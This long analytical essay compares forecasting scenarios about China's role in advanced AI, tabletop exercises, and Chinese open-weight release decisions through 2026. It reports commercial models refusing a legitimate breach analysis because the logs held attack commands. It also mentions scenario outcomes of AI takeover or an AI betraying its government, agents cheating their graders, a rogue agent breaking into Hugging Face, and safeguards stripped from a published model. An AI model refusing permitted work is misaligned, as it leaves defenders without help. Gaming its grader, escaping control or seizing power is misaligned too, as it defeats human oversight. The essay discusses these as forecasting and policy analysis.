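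In CFG's "Plateau" scenario, research is never automated. Developers run short of good data, and AI agents learn to cheat the software that grades them. Smaller open models spread, and they are adapted to local languages and can run on phones and laptops. Governments stop believing that AI will give them a decisive military advantage, so China has little reason to merge its laboratories or steal a model.

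The plateau scenario has two endings. One is a calm slowdown in which open models keep prices low. In the other, an American company publishes a capable agent, and a research group removes its safeguards. After a wave of cyberattacks, the United States, the European Union and China all ban the publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest models in the scenario passed ten times that amount in 2026, so the ban also covers models well below the frontier. China agrees to this restriction while AI progress is slow, which suggests that fear of helping a rival is not the only reason to close models.

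China plays a small part in CFG's remaining scenario, "Big AI". Chip shortages leave its companies more than a year behind by early 2027. Beijing invests heavily but avoids an arms race because AI agents aren't yet decisive in war. The United States restricts open models, and CFG doesn't describe what Chinese developers do with theirs.

### China catches up on chips

Romeo Dean, who wrote AI 2027's security supplement, later posted the scenario *A 2032 Takeoff Story* under his first name (romeo, 2025). He wrote it over three Sundays and warns that it isn't well researched, but he considers it close to what he expects. In the story, AI systems automate coding in January 2033, and the plot then branches according to how quickly they improve.

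The Chinese storyline is mostly about the machines that make chips. In late 2026 Beijing raises its yearly subsidies for the chip industry from about $40 billion to $120 billion. The money creates national champions such as Huawei in chip design, SMIC in manufacturing and SMEE in lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. State hackers focus on ASML, the Dutch leader in lithography. By late 2027 China can mass-produce chips comparable to American chips from 2020, and in early 2031 it masters the most advanced type of lithography.

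At that point China's chip production, adjusted for quality, is half of the West's, up from a tenth six years earlier. That ratio has grown by about 30% a year, and at that rate China catches up in roughly two and a half years, during the second half of 2033.

The winner depends on whether superintelligence comes before or after this date. In the fast branch, an American company finds a much more efficient kind of algorithm and builds a superintelligence by the end of summer 2033. China's spies have the code, but reproducing the earlier model that made the discovery would take a six-month training run on American user data. China considers stealing the weights, but the company guards its development machines well, so the thieves would have to wait until the company deployed the model on less secure servers around the world. America wins the race and then loses control of its AI.

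In the slow branch, AI systems learn from their work, so progress depends on how many are in use. China overtakes the United States in chip production in early 2034 with a huge robot workforce. Its companies pay $500 for the equivalent of an H100 chip, compared with $2,500 in America. China automates AI research late in 2034, despite American sabotage, and has a superintelligence by June 2035. The United States is four months behind and surrenders before the end of that year. China keeps control of its AI and ends up with most of the galaxies.

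romeo doesn't think China is better at controlling AI in general. He gives it the good result in the slow branch because slow progress leaves more time for safety work and also favours the country with more factories. He has since become less confident about the chips, and puts his lithography dates at about the 30th percentile of his expectations. If China needed several more years, it could lose the slow branch as well.

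The summary partly attributes China's conduct in that branch to its being "already centralized anyway", but in the main text no laboratories merge, and several Chinese companies invent the new learning method separately in 2033. The subsidies concentrate chip production but do not put all AI researchers in one project. The story also contains no decision about publishing weights.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

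Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents two short scenarios as part of a policy argument. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American laboratories introduce in 2028. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese systems are popular in poorer countries.

The difference comes from American policy. China stays close in the second scenario because its companies smuggle chips, rent restricted ones in foreign datacentres and distill American models. No one steals weights, and the Chinese laboratories remain separate companies. Anthropic asks for stricter chip controls, legal and technical measures against distillation, and more exports of American AI.

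Anthropic would benefit commercially from these policies because it sells access to closed models, its Chinese competitors often charge less, and it says it has been a target of distillation. This doesn't make its evidence wrong. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which would be a serious handicap.

The choice of scenarios favours Anthropic's case, however. Strict controls produce a large American lead, and weak controls produce a close race. In neither scenario do strict controls fail because China learns to make good chips, as in romeo's slow branch, or does China stay behind despite weak controls. Both stories assume how much the controls matter, so a reader can't use them to judge that. Anthropic's time frame does make it easier to neglect Chinese chipmaking, which isn't decisive in romeo's story until the 2030s.

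Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese labs seemed to be abandoning open source and keeping their best models proprietary. Neither scenario shows where this leads by 2028. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing model weights that summer, so the observation fitted some Chinese companies better than others.

### The scenarios compared

The table lists how each story depicts China. The dates in the second column are approximate because the writers use different thresholds for automated research.

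| Scenario | Automated research | Who develops AI in China | Release policy | Theft by China | China's lag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Mid-2027 | Merged project led by DeepCent | Not stated; closed by implication | Weights of Agent-2, February 2027 | 6 months, then 2 | AI takeover, or China's AI betrays it |
| AI Futures Project, several American rivals | September 2027 | DeepCent, no merger | Not stated for weights | Agent-2 in early 2027, Agent-4 in October | Over 6 months, then briefly ahead | AIs divide space; the Party falls |
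| CFG, Arms race | Late 2027 to mid-2028 | Consortium with the government | Stops publishing in late 2026 | Weights of several models, 2027 | Level in June 2027, then somewhat behind | War over Taiwan, or armed truce |
| CFG, Take-off | Summer 2028 | UnboundAI, with state support | Publishes weights; best model API-only in 2029 | None described | A few months or less | Abundance, or AI takeover |
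| CFG, Diplomacy | Late 2029 or mid-2031 | Companies | Open models banned above a threshold in 2029 | None described | Not stated | Licensing, or a weakening pause |
| CFG, Big AI | Not reached | Companies | Not stated | None described | Over a year in early 2027 | American companies dominate |
| CFG, Plateau | Not reached | Companies | Ban above a threshold in one ending | None described | Not stated | Mild slowdown, or widespread cybercrime |
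| romeo, fast branch | February 2033 | Companies, with state-backed chipmakers | Not stated | Algorithms and code | Behind, amount not stated | America wins, then loses control |
| romeo, slow branch | Late 2034 | "Already centralized" | Not stated | News of the new algorithms | Ahead by 4 months in 2035 | China wins |
| Anthropic, large lead | Not stated | Companies | Not stated | Distillation, mostly blocked | 12–24 months | Democracies set the rules |
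| Anthropic, close race | Not stated | Companies | Not stated | Distillation continues | A few months | China gains influence |

Only AI 2027 and CFG's arms race include all three of a merger, a theft of weights and closed models, and AI 2027 never shows China deciding to close its models. In most of the others, China does at most one of these things. Seven of the eleven rows contain no explicit policy on publishing weights, so the scenarios give much less support to the idea that China will close its models than to the idea that it will spy.

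### Shared authors and shared habits

The three stories in which China steals weights also share contributors. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland worked on AI 2027, helped shape the AI Futures Project's later scenario and advised CFG. Daan Juijn, one of CFG's authors, gave feedback on the later scenario. CFG notes that its advisers don't necessarily endorse its conclusions, but they may well have influenced its assumptions.

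Suppose a reader gives a Chinese theft a 50% chance, and believes that a good forecaster is twice as likely to predict a theft if one is coming than if one isn't. One such prediction raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. Three independent predictions would raise them to 8 to 1, or 89%. If two of the forecasters took the idea from the third, the odds would still be only 2 to 1. The real case is somewhere between independence and copying, since the writers know each other's work but can disagree with it.

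The method can also produce similar stories. Kokotajlo and Lifland organized a workshop where participants wrote their own scenarios, and romeo gives his readers similar exercises. He advises beginners to focus mainly on companies in the United States and the leadership in China, unless they know enough about Chinese companies to do otherwise. This is sensible advice for someone with limited time, but a writer who follows it will have American companies making separate decisions and a Chinese government making one, so China will look centralized from the start.

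### Role-play exercises

A tabletop exercise can produce events that a single author might not think of, because one player can upset another's plans. Its designers still choose the teams, rules and starting position. How much it can show about China depends on whether anyone plays China and how much they know about the country.

Intelligence Rising is one of the longest-running exercises about AI competition. It began in 2018 as a free-form role-play, and its designers wrote the first structured version in Oxford in 2019. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), there are usually four teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours. In one session, teams assigned talent to research each turn and used budget or political influence to take two other actions,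 which a game master judged. New research papers unlocked new products.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' observations of 43 games over four years. Players repeatedly made international agreements and then struggled to keep them, whereas American leaders in AI 2027 refuse a treaty because they are ahead. Cybersecurity often mattered a great deal in the games, and sudden crises changed their course.

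The pattern that facilitators noticed doesn't show in how many of the 43 games the Chinese government took over its company, stole a model or stopped publication. That rate would be more informative, though it would describe the players as much as China. Giving the government and DeepSeek separate seats helps because any merger then has to happen during the game. But a single team for the whole Chinese state can hide disagreements between ministries, local governments and the Party leadership. The paper came out only a month after DeepSeek released R1, so most players had little reason to think of open weights as a Chinese strategy.

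In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players form a simulated committee of the US National Security Council and recommend an American response to a crisis. A simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion. Each scenario combines an acute crisis with a sign that much more powerful AI is on the way (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*).

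*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises about an AI-generated virus that accidentally escapes and causes a pandemic. The 119 participants in the ten exercises were senior officials, analysts and subject specialists.

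RAND ran 52 sessions of this kind in a year, according to Rich Girven. They were based on nine scenarios and lasted two hours each, with more than 1,400 player hours in total, which works out to about 13 people per session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of simulations.

These players all play the American side, and RAND's designers choose China's actions when they write the crisis. More sessions can therefore show a lot about how American officials might respond to a Chinese project, but not whether China would start one. Girven describes the aim as preparedness, which the design suits much better than prediction.

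The AI Futures Project runs its own exercises, with players for governments, companies and the AI systems. In its later scenario, the world comes close to war and then signs a grand treaty within a few months. Kokotajlo says this seems too fast and too optimistic to him, but that similar things happen quite often in the group's games. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising report similar experience. Players who have spent an afternoon in the same room may reach agreement more easily than two governments would.

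Two games suggest that the result can depend heavily on which government is competent and worried about AI. In one, an unusually competent and worried American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had these qualities and the other players behaved roughly as expected in reality. The AI systems won easily, and China had much less leverage than the United States. With only one game of each kind, the players or luck could explain the difference.

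The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Its value would depend on the Chinese team having real choices, because an American plan to disrupt one secured site would be of little use against six companies and could not remove weights that people had already downloaded.

Most players in exercises of this kind come from Western governments, companies and universities. When they play China, they often have to rely on the same articles and scenarios as everyone else. If they merge the Chinese laboratories, this may show only that the idea is familiar. A mixed group of Chinese officials, engineers and company managers might decide differently, or make the same decisions for reasons that Western players had missed.

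### How Chinese readers first met AI 2027

All the scenarios in the table come from American or European organisations and their staff. Chinese reactions to AI 2027 are one way to find out which assumptions look doubtful to Chinese readers, but many of the first Chinese-language reports left out the parts about China.

The most prominent article appeared less than a day after AI 2027, and both Sina Finance and The Paper, a large news site, carried it. Its timeline went from expensive models and automated programming to superhuman research without mentioning China. A cheerful post on Tencent News kept the line about China waking up in mid-2026, which the writer joked had already happened, but omitted DeepCent and the rivalry with the United States. A video on Bilibili contained only the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, so it left out the later discussion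 of nationalization and the race with China.

Smaller outlets often gave fuller accounts. One blogger described the merger, the espionage and the betrayal by China's AI, but used an indirect nickname for China. Another writer called AI 2027 a work of science fiction, then covered the stolen model, Taiwan and both endings in a post that had 24 views two weeks later.

It isn't clear who removed the political material. Writers may have censored themselves to protect their accounts, or editors may have made the cuts. There is no evidence that the government ordered them, and readers in China could still open the AI 2027 website without special software that April. Several articles gave the same wrong page count, 76 instead of 71, so their writers were probably copying from one another, and the repeated omissions could come from one cautious editor.

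Some observers have suggested treating stricter censorship of such forecasts as a sign that Beijing has begun to take AGI more seriously. This sign would be hard to interpret, because Chinese censors care especially about material that could mobilise large numbers of people, and most of these posts had very small audiences. Censors might leave a forecast up because few people had seen it, whatever the leadership thought about AGI.

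The liveliest discussion was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread about AI 2027 had more than 155,000 views. Many users objected to China being cast as the villain, and some suspected the forecast was meant to influence American policy. Others took it more seriously because of Kokotajlo's record. One contributor questioned its assumptions about how hard alignment is and warned against developing AGI in secret. Another thought political instability could change the timeline.

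## Why a trailing country might publish its models, and when it might stop

Most of the scenarios don't explain why a Chinese company would give away a model that was expensive to train. The reasons matter for forecasting because they suggest what would have to change before the releases ended. A company that publishes to win foreign customers might stop once it has enough of them, while a state that encourages publication to weaken American companies might want it to continue as long as those companies lead.

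### What a trailing developer gains

A little-known company can attract foreign users quickly by letting them download its model for free. The download site Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in August 2026, according to Xu, Wang and colleagues in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised that November). Alibaba also charges customers to run Qwen on its cloud, so free downloads can lead to paying customers.

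Publishing a model also helps with trust, because a foreign company that would never send confidential data to a server in China can run a Chinese model on its own machines. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face. The response team wanted to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded attacker events, but the commercial models it tried through APIs refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware, so no outside provider saw the data.

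Outsiders may also improve a published model or find better ways to use it. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) examined the effect of Meta making its LLaMA model available to researchers in February 2023, by comparing about 6,400 language-model researchers on the code-sharing site GitHub with 4,800 programmers who worked on other software. The researchers' activity rose by 40–140% relative to the comparison group, depending on the method and period. But their activity was already rising somewhat before the release, and the data don't show who used LLaMA, so the model may have caused only part of the increase. A well-known open model probably also helps its developer recruit researchers, although this is harder to measure.

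Open models also push rivals to lower their prices or offer a clearly better product, since any cloud provider can host them. Commey reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the cost of a long test attack on a simulated network at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The Opus figure is about 70 times the DeepSeek one, but the estimates are based on advertised prices and don't adjust for how well each model did.

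American export controls may give China a further reason to publish its models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) argues that the controls make openness more attractive, because a shared pool of models and tools makes China less dependent on foreign-controlled technology.

### What it gives up

A company that publishes its weights loses some API revenue to other providers of the same model. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half its short-term costs. They conclude that companies publish mainly because outside developers' work will improve later versions. But they infer the size of this long-term benefit by assuming that companies' choices were profitable overall. State support or a founder's belief in open research could explain the same choices.

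A developer loses less revenue by publishing a model when the model is hard to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for its Kimi K3, so most users will pay somebody to run it for them, and many may pay Moonshot.

Most of the harm from misuse of a published model falls on people other than its developer. Commey points out that a developer in this position may publish more than is good for society. A government has to deal with hacked banks and hospitals in its own country, so officials may want to stop a release that the developer considers profitable.

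The other drawbacks are strategic. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states try to preserve their power relative to rivals, and that a state could use AI to dominate others militarily. A country that published a model capable of automating research would help any foreign government with enough chips build such systems too.

### Formal models of the decision

Several researchers have described release decisions mathematically. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, treat AI development as a race in which the winner takes everything. Each developer has a position, measured in scientific progress, and cares only about its distance from its best competitor. Publishing moves the developer forward by an amount δ, because outsiders contribute to its work, but it also moves the competitors forward. The developer should publish if

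δ > (best competitor's position after publication) − (best competitor's position before it).

Suppose the American leader is at 100, a second American company is at 97 and a Chinese company is at 92. The Chinese company publishes its model and gains 3, while the leader gains 1 and the second American company gains 2. The Chinese company is now at 95 and the leader at 101, so the Chinese company's deficit falls from 8 to 6. Helping the second American company doesn't add to that deficit, because that company is still behind the leader. If the leader published its model, it might also gain 3 and reach 103, but the second American company might gain 8 from the better model and reach 105.

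Mladenovic and colleagues expect that a developer will publish its models if it is far enough behind, even when everyone else keeps theirs closed. This holds only if the leader learns little from weaker models. They leave out revenue, misuse and military uses, and warn that small errors in the estimated gains can change the answer.

Habibi considers a company whose model is better than the best open one. In each period, the company can publish the model permanently or keep it closed until the next. If it publishes, outsiders improve the model and the company's own products benefit. If it stays closed, it can sell access, but the outsiders work on the competing open model instead. The company publishes when its lead is small, because customers won't pay much for a slightly better model, and stays closed once the lead passes a threshold. Data on 86 models fit this pattern. A 10-point larger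 lead on MMLU, a general-knowledge test scored out of 100, was associated with a 10–11 percentage point lower chance of an open release.

A Chinese company can be well behind OpenAI and still have a reason to close its model, if that model is much better than the best open alternative. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai compete closely, so none of them is likely to have such a lead for long. If Beijing merged them, the next-best open model might come from a much weaker developer, and the merged project would have more to gain from secrecy. Centralization could therefore lead to closed models even if nobody in the government had decided to close them.

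Habibi also expects companies with a moderately large range of products to publish most readily, because small companies depend on selling access and the very largest don't need outside help. The Chinese companies didn't fit this pattern well in 2026. Alibaba has a very large range of products but withheld its flagship, while the three startups kept publishing. The startups may have done so because they had less revenue to lose, since they had too few chips to serve many customers or had trouble selling access abroad.

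Xu and colleagues study an established developer that expects a new competitor. Customers become reluctant to switch as they get better at using the developer's model, but the information it publishes makes the competitor's model easier to adopt. If this experience matters little, the developer opens its model fully and charges a high fee until its customers leave. If it matters more, the developer publishes less to keep them. If it matters a great deal, the developer charges less and publishes more again, because customers who know the model well will probably stay. This suggests a reason to publish early and close later, since companies that have built products around Qwen might pay for a closed version to avoid starting again with another model.

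### Would open models arrive too late?

None of these formal models includes an AI system that speeds up its developer's research. Alexander (2025), in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, argued that such a speedup would make open models nearly irrelevant. The leading companies were a year or two ahead of the best open models, and he expected that gap to persist. If the takeoff also lasted a year or two, then by the time the leaders' systems passed human level, open models would be only somewhat better than they were in 2025. They would be no check on a company that had superintelligence.

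In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, which programs better than the best engineers, in March 2027. It has a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence, which is far better than people at almost everything, in December. The table adds two possible lags to these dates.

| Milestone | OpenBrain | Open model, 4 months behind | Open model, 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | July 2027 | March 2028 |
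| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | December 2027 | August 2028 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | December 2028 |

With a 12-month lag, Alexander is right, because nobody can download a superhuman coder until three months after OpenBrain has superintelligence. With a 4-month lag, an openly released superhuman coder arrives in July, a month before OpenBrain's superhuman researcher. The open release comes before the superhuman researcher if the lag is under five months, and before superintelligence if it is under nine.

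By 2026, the lag was shorter than the estimated year or two. According to Commey, the AI Security Institute found in July that on cyber tasks, leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag also varies by skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a front-end coding leaderboard within a day, according to The Wire China (2026). A lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight superhuman coder between July and October 2027, before superintelligence but possibly after the superhuman researcher.

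These lags compare only released models, however. If the leader used a model internally for three months before releasing it, a measured lag of four months would mean an actual lag of seven. Alexander expects companies to release few new models during the takeoff, because they would rather spend their resources on faster research. Outsiders would then struggle to tell how far behind the open models were.

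The length of the takeoff matters as much as the lag. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder. At 75% of the scenario's pace, which is roughly how fast the AI 2027 team found real progress to be, those nine months become twelve, and an open coder with a 12-month lag arrives in the same month as superintelligence. AI 2027 gives a range of up to about five times faster or slower, so the nine months could be less than two months or almost four years. An open coder with a four-month lag would arrive after superintelligence in the first case, while even one with a two-year lag would arrive before it in the second.

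An open model could also arrive in time and still matter little, because most people who downloaded it would have far fewer chips than OpenBrain.

### Why the lag may grow

The table keeps the lag constant while research speeds up. But with the scenario's multipliers for August 2027, OpenBrain makes 25 months of ordinary algorithmic progress each month and DeepCent makes 10, so the gap grows by 15 months of ordinary progress every month.

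If the gap is 30 ordinary months in August, DeepCent needs three calendar months to reach OpenBrain's August position. The scenario's figure of two months instead measures how long ago OpenBrain was where DeepCent is in August. If both multipliers stay the same, the gap grows to 90 ordinary months by December, and DeepCent needs nine calendar months to cover it. Any delay before DeepCent publishes would add to that.

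DeepCent also owes much of its speed to a stolen model. A Chinese company without one might have a multiplier of 3, and the gap would then grow by 22 months of ordinary progress every month. The multiplier covers only algorithms, to which AI 2027 attributes about half of current AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power, where the United States also leads.

AI 2027 notes that this divergence is limited because faster research also reaches diminishing returns sooner. If human researchers would have run out of major improvements after five to ten years, AI systems working 100 times faster would do so within weeks. Suppose that point is 90 months of ordinary-speed progress beyond OpenBrain's position in August. OpenBrain gets there in less than four months and DeepCent in twelve. Once both have reached it, their algorithms are about equally good, though OpenBrain still has more chips.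 The lag would matter mainly during the eight months in between, when OpenBrain could use its advantage in ways that DeepCent couldn't reverse.

Alexander's conclusion could therefore be right even though open models were closer to the frontier in 2026 than he expected, but only if the gap widens once AI systems do most of the research.

### Hacking and the pressure to stop

Alexander also predicted that governments would fear AI-assisted hacking before AI-assisted bioterrorism, because AI systems were improving quickly at coding, hackers don't need a laboratory, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He expected growing pressure on companies such as Meta and DeepSeek to stop releasing models until they were sure nobody could get the models to hack.

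The first part has held up well. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and gave it only to selected American organizations, because it could find and exploit security holes on its own and might help people develop bioweapons. In July, Shen (2026) quoted Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy, as saying China might also decide such models were too dangerous to release, especially openly.

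Chinese companies did change their releases that year, but less drastically than Alexander described. Moonshot removed cyber-related training data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and DeepSeek set written safety conditions for publishing weights. Beijing proposed export controls in October. Meta introduced Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights, but Xu and colleagues treat this as a competitive decision, so it is weak evidence that fear of hacking led a company to close a model.

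Removing training data doesn't fully meet Alexander's condition, since users could train a downloaded model on cyber material themselves. A delay helps only if defenders use the time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models the release of systems up to Mythos, finds that the outcome depends on the gap between defenders' and attackers' abilities, whatever their overall level. Commey gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders finish their protective work before the public release and before attackers find a substitute:

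P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the delay in years. Commey's illustrative rates are 2.5 and 0.95 per year, so defenders need about five months on average and attackers about a year. A two-week delay then gives the defenders a 9% chance, while a one-year delay gives them 70%. The real rates are unknown, but a delay as short as Z.ai's would protect few systems unless defenders could work much faster than this.

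Defenders need models that can deal with attacks, which also creates pressure to keep publishing them. Hugging Face might have taken longer to understand its break-in if Z.ai had kept GLM 5.2 closed.

### Would a trailing country keep publishing during a takeoff?

Suppose a Chinese company has a model that automates AI research, but an American company has had a better one for several months. If the Chinese company published its weights, the leader would learn little from them, but everyone else would get an alternative to the leader's model. The leader then couldn't charge as much for access or demand as many political concessions in return. China could also profit from a model it gave away, because the Tony Blair Institute expects most of AI's economic and strategic value to come from deploying and adapting models, and China has many factories that could use them. A monopoly would be worth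 more as AI became more powerful, so China would have more reason to prevent one.

This argument is weaker if the gap is growing quickly. An open model that was a reasonable substitute in August could be a poor one by December. Price competition also matters less to a leader that uses its best model mainly for its own research. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *How do open AI models affect incentive to race* thinks open models probably reduce the profit incentive to race. But a leader with government funding, or one that expects superintelligence within months, may care little about this year's profits.

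The American companies in second place are a more serious problem for China. In the earlier example, publication moved the second American company from 97 to 99. If the published model could automate research, and that company had many more chips than its Chinese rival, it might gain 8 points instead of 2 and reach 105. The Chinese company would then be 10 points behind its best competitor, up from 8 before. Beijing might still prefer two strong American companies to one that was far ahead, but a government that cared only about catching up would keep the model secret.

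A government might also close the model to protect what is left of its military position. Foreign intelligence services could study published weights to learn what Chinese AI can do and where it fails. Criminals could use the same model against Chinese companies.

But withholding a model works only against people who can't get a similar one elsewhere. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises this objection to American restrictions, which may control only who can use an ability easily, rather than the ability itself. Commey calculates that if someone acquires a substitute at an average rate of λ per year, a release still adds a fraction e^(−λt) of the model's usefulness to that person after t years. The American leader already has something better, so it gains almost nothing. A foreign laboratory that would need four months on average to get a substitute has a 78% chance of having one after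 six months, so the release adds only 22%. A small criminal group with no other source gains the full amount.

For a trailing country, misuse is a better reason to stop publishing its models than fear of helping the leader. Officials are likely to worry about misuse before companies do, because companies gain customers by publishing, while the state has to deal with the attacks.

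## What Chinese companies have released

Five of the six Chinese developers published the weights of at least one flagship model in 2026, and ByteDance appears to be the exception. The terms were stricter than a year earlier. From July, companies usually sold access for one or two weeks before they posted the weights, and several dropped their permissive licences. In October they began to announce that they had removed hacking material from the training data. Alibaba published its largest model in August and withheld its successor in November.

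The table lists the main models from DeepSeek's R1 to early December 2026. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The wait is the time from the model's launch to the publication of its weights.

| Launch | Model | Developer | Parameters | Weights | Wait | Abilities deliberately reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | Published | None | None announced |
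| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Alibaba | Not disclosed | Withheld | – | None announced |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 1 trillion | Published | None | None announced |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | Over 1 trillion | Withheld | – | None announced |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 1 trillion | Published | None | None announced |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai | 744 billion | Published | None | None announced |
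| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | Published | None reported | None announced |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 753 billion | Published | None reported | None announced |
| By July 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | Not disclosed | Withheld | – | None announced |
| Mid-2026 | Top models | ByteDance | Not disclosed | Withheld | – | None announced |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | Published | 11 days | None announced |
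| 3 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | Published | 10 days | None announced |
| 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 753 billion | Published | 14 days | None announced |
| 28 August 2026 | Hy4 preview | Tencent | 770 billion | Published | None | None announced |
| 24 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | About 3 trillion | Promised by 4 November | Up to 11 days | Hacking |
| 4 November 2026 | Hy4 | Tencent | 770 billion in the preview | Published | 16 days | Hacking |
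| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | Withheld | – | Hacking; help with weapons of mass destruction |
| 23 November 2026 | GLM-5.4 | Z.ai | About 750 billion | Promised, no date | – | Safety work before publication |

Moonshot probably released the weights of K3.1 Pro as promised, since the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* later ranked it as the strongest open-weight model.

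### The pattern until mid-2026

At the end of 2025, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were publishing the weights of their best models at launch. Alibaba and ByteDance kept their strongest models closed, although Alibaba published the weights of many smaller ones.

In February 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. It had about twice as many parameters as the company's GLM-4.5 (SemiAnalysis, *GLM-5.1*). In June, GLM-5.2 ranked first among open models and third among all available models on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score from the testing company Artificial Analysis (DeepLearning.AI, *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*).

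The open models also grew about fourfold in 18 months, from R1's 671 billion parameters to K3's 2.8 trillion. Far fewer people can run a model as large as K3 on their own machines, so publishing the weights now helps cloud companies and large organisations more than hobbyists.

### Later weights and stricter licences

K3 was the first model in the table whose weights were released later than the model itself. Moonshot offered it through apps and an API on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) explains that the company was settling technical details with the firms that would host the model. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) confirms that the weights came out.

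Alibaba, Z.ai and Tencent then did much the same. Tencent (2026) said when it launched Hy4 that it planned to release the weights "in the coming days", and it did so on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). The four confirmed waits average just under 13 days. Tencent had, however, published the weights of an early version of Hy4 the day it announced that version.

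Two weeks make little difference to a rival laboratory that is several months behind or ahead, but they are more useful to the developer, which is the only seller while attention is highest. Moonshot had reached $300 million in annual recurring revenue in June, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8*. At that rate, 11 days of revenue would be about $9 million, and the days after a launch probably bring in more than average.

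Waiting to release a model's weights also gives outsiders time to test the model before its developer takes that irreversible step. The British and American government testing institutes published their results on K3 on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. Z.ai used its two-week wait to run safety tests on GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners.

The licences changed over the same summer. K3's weights came with restrictive terms, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, and Alibaba wrote its own commercial licence for Qwen3.8-Max. Z.ai dropped the MIT licence for GLM-5.3 and required a security review from providers with more than $10 billion in revenue (Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*). The review requirement most affects large cloud companies, which could expose many users to a dangerous model but are also best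 able to take Z.ai's customers.

Z.ai went further in November with GLM-5.4, offering it only to subscribers at first, with an API to follow after a safety evaluation and the weights after further safety work. Xataka gives the example of the financial company Revolut, which had 2,000 engineers programming with GLM-5.3 on its own servers. Such a customer can't move to GLM-5.4 without sending its work to Z.ai. Z.ai gave no date for the weights, so this might still turn out to be an ordinary delay.

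### Alibaba's closed flagships

Alibaba already had separate product lines in 2024 for a large open model, Qwen-72B, and a larger closed one, according to *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Alibaba offered a 2024 version of Qwen-Max only through its chat service and API, and did the same with Qwen2.5-Max in 2025. Webster's newsletter describes a decision by Alibaba in the spring of 2026 as the first time it kept its top model proprietary, which is too late if "top" means largest.

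The disagreement is partly about the word "flagship". Alibaba had released the weights of several models that it called flagships, and outsiders could reasonably treat the best of these as its main product. But the first Max model whose weights it released was Qwen3.8-Max, on 13 August 2026. Earlier Max models, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max, were closed.

The rest of the Qwen 3.8 series was also unusually open. Alibaba published a version with 27 billion parameters and another, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with 125 billion, of which the model uses only 6 billion at a time (Constantin, 2026, *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*). The models in the series ranged from one that can run on a good home computer to one that needs a datacentre.

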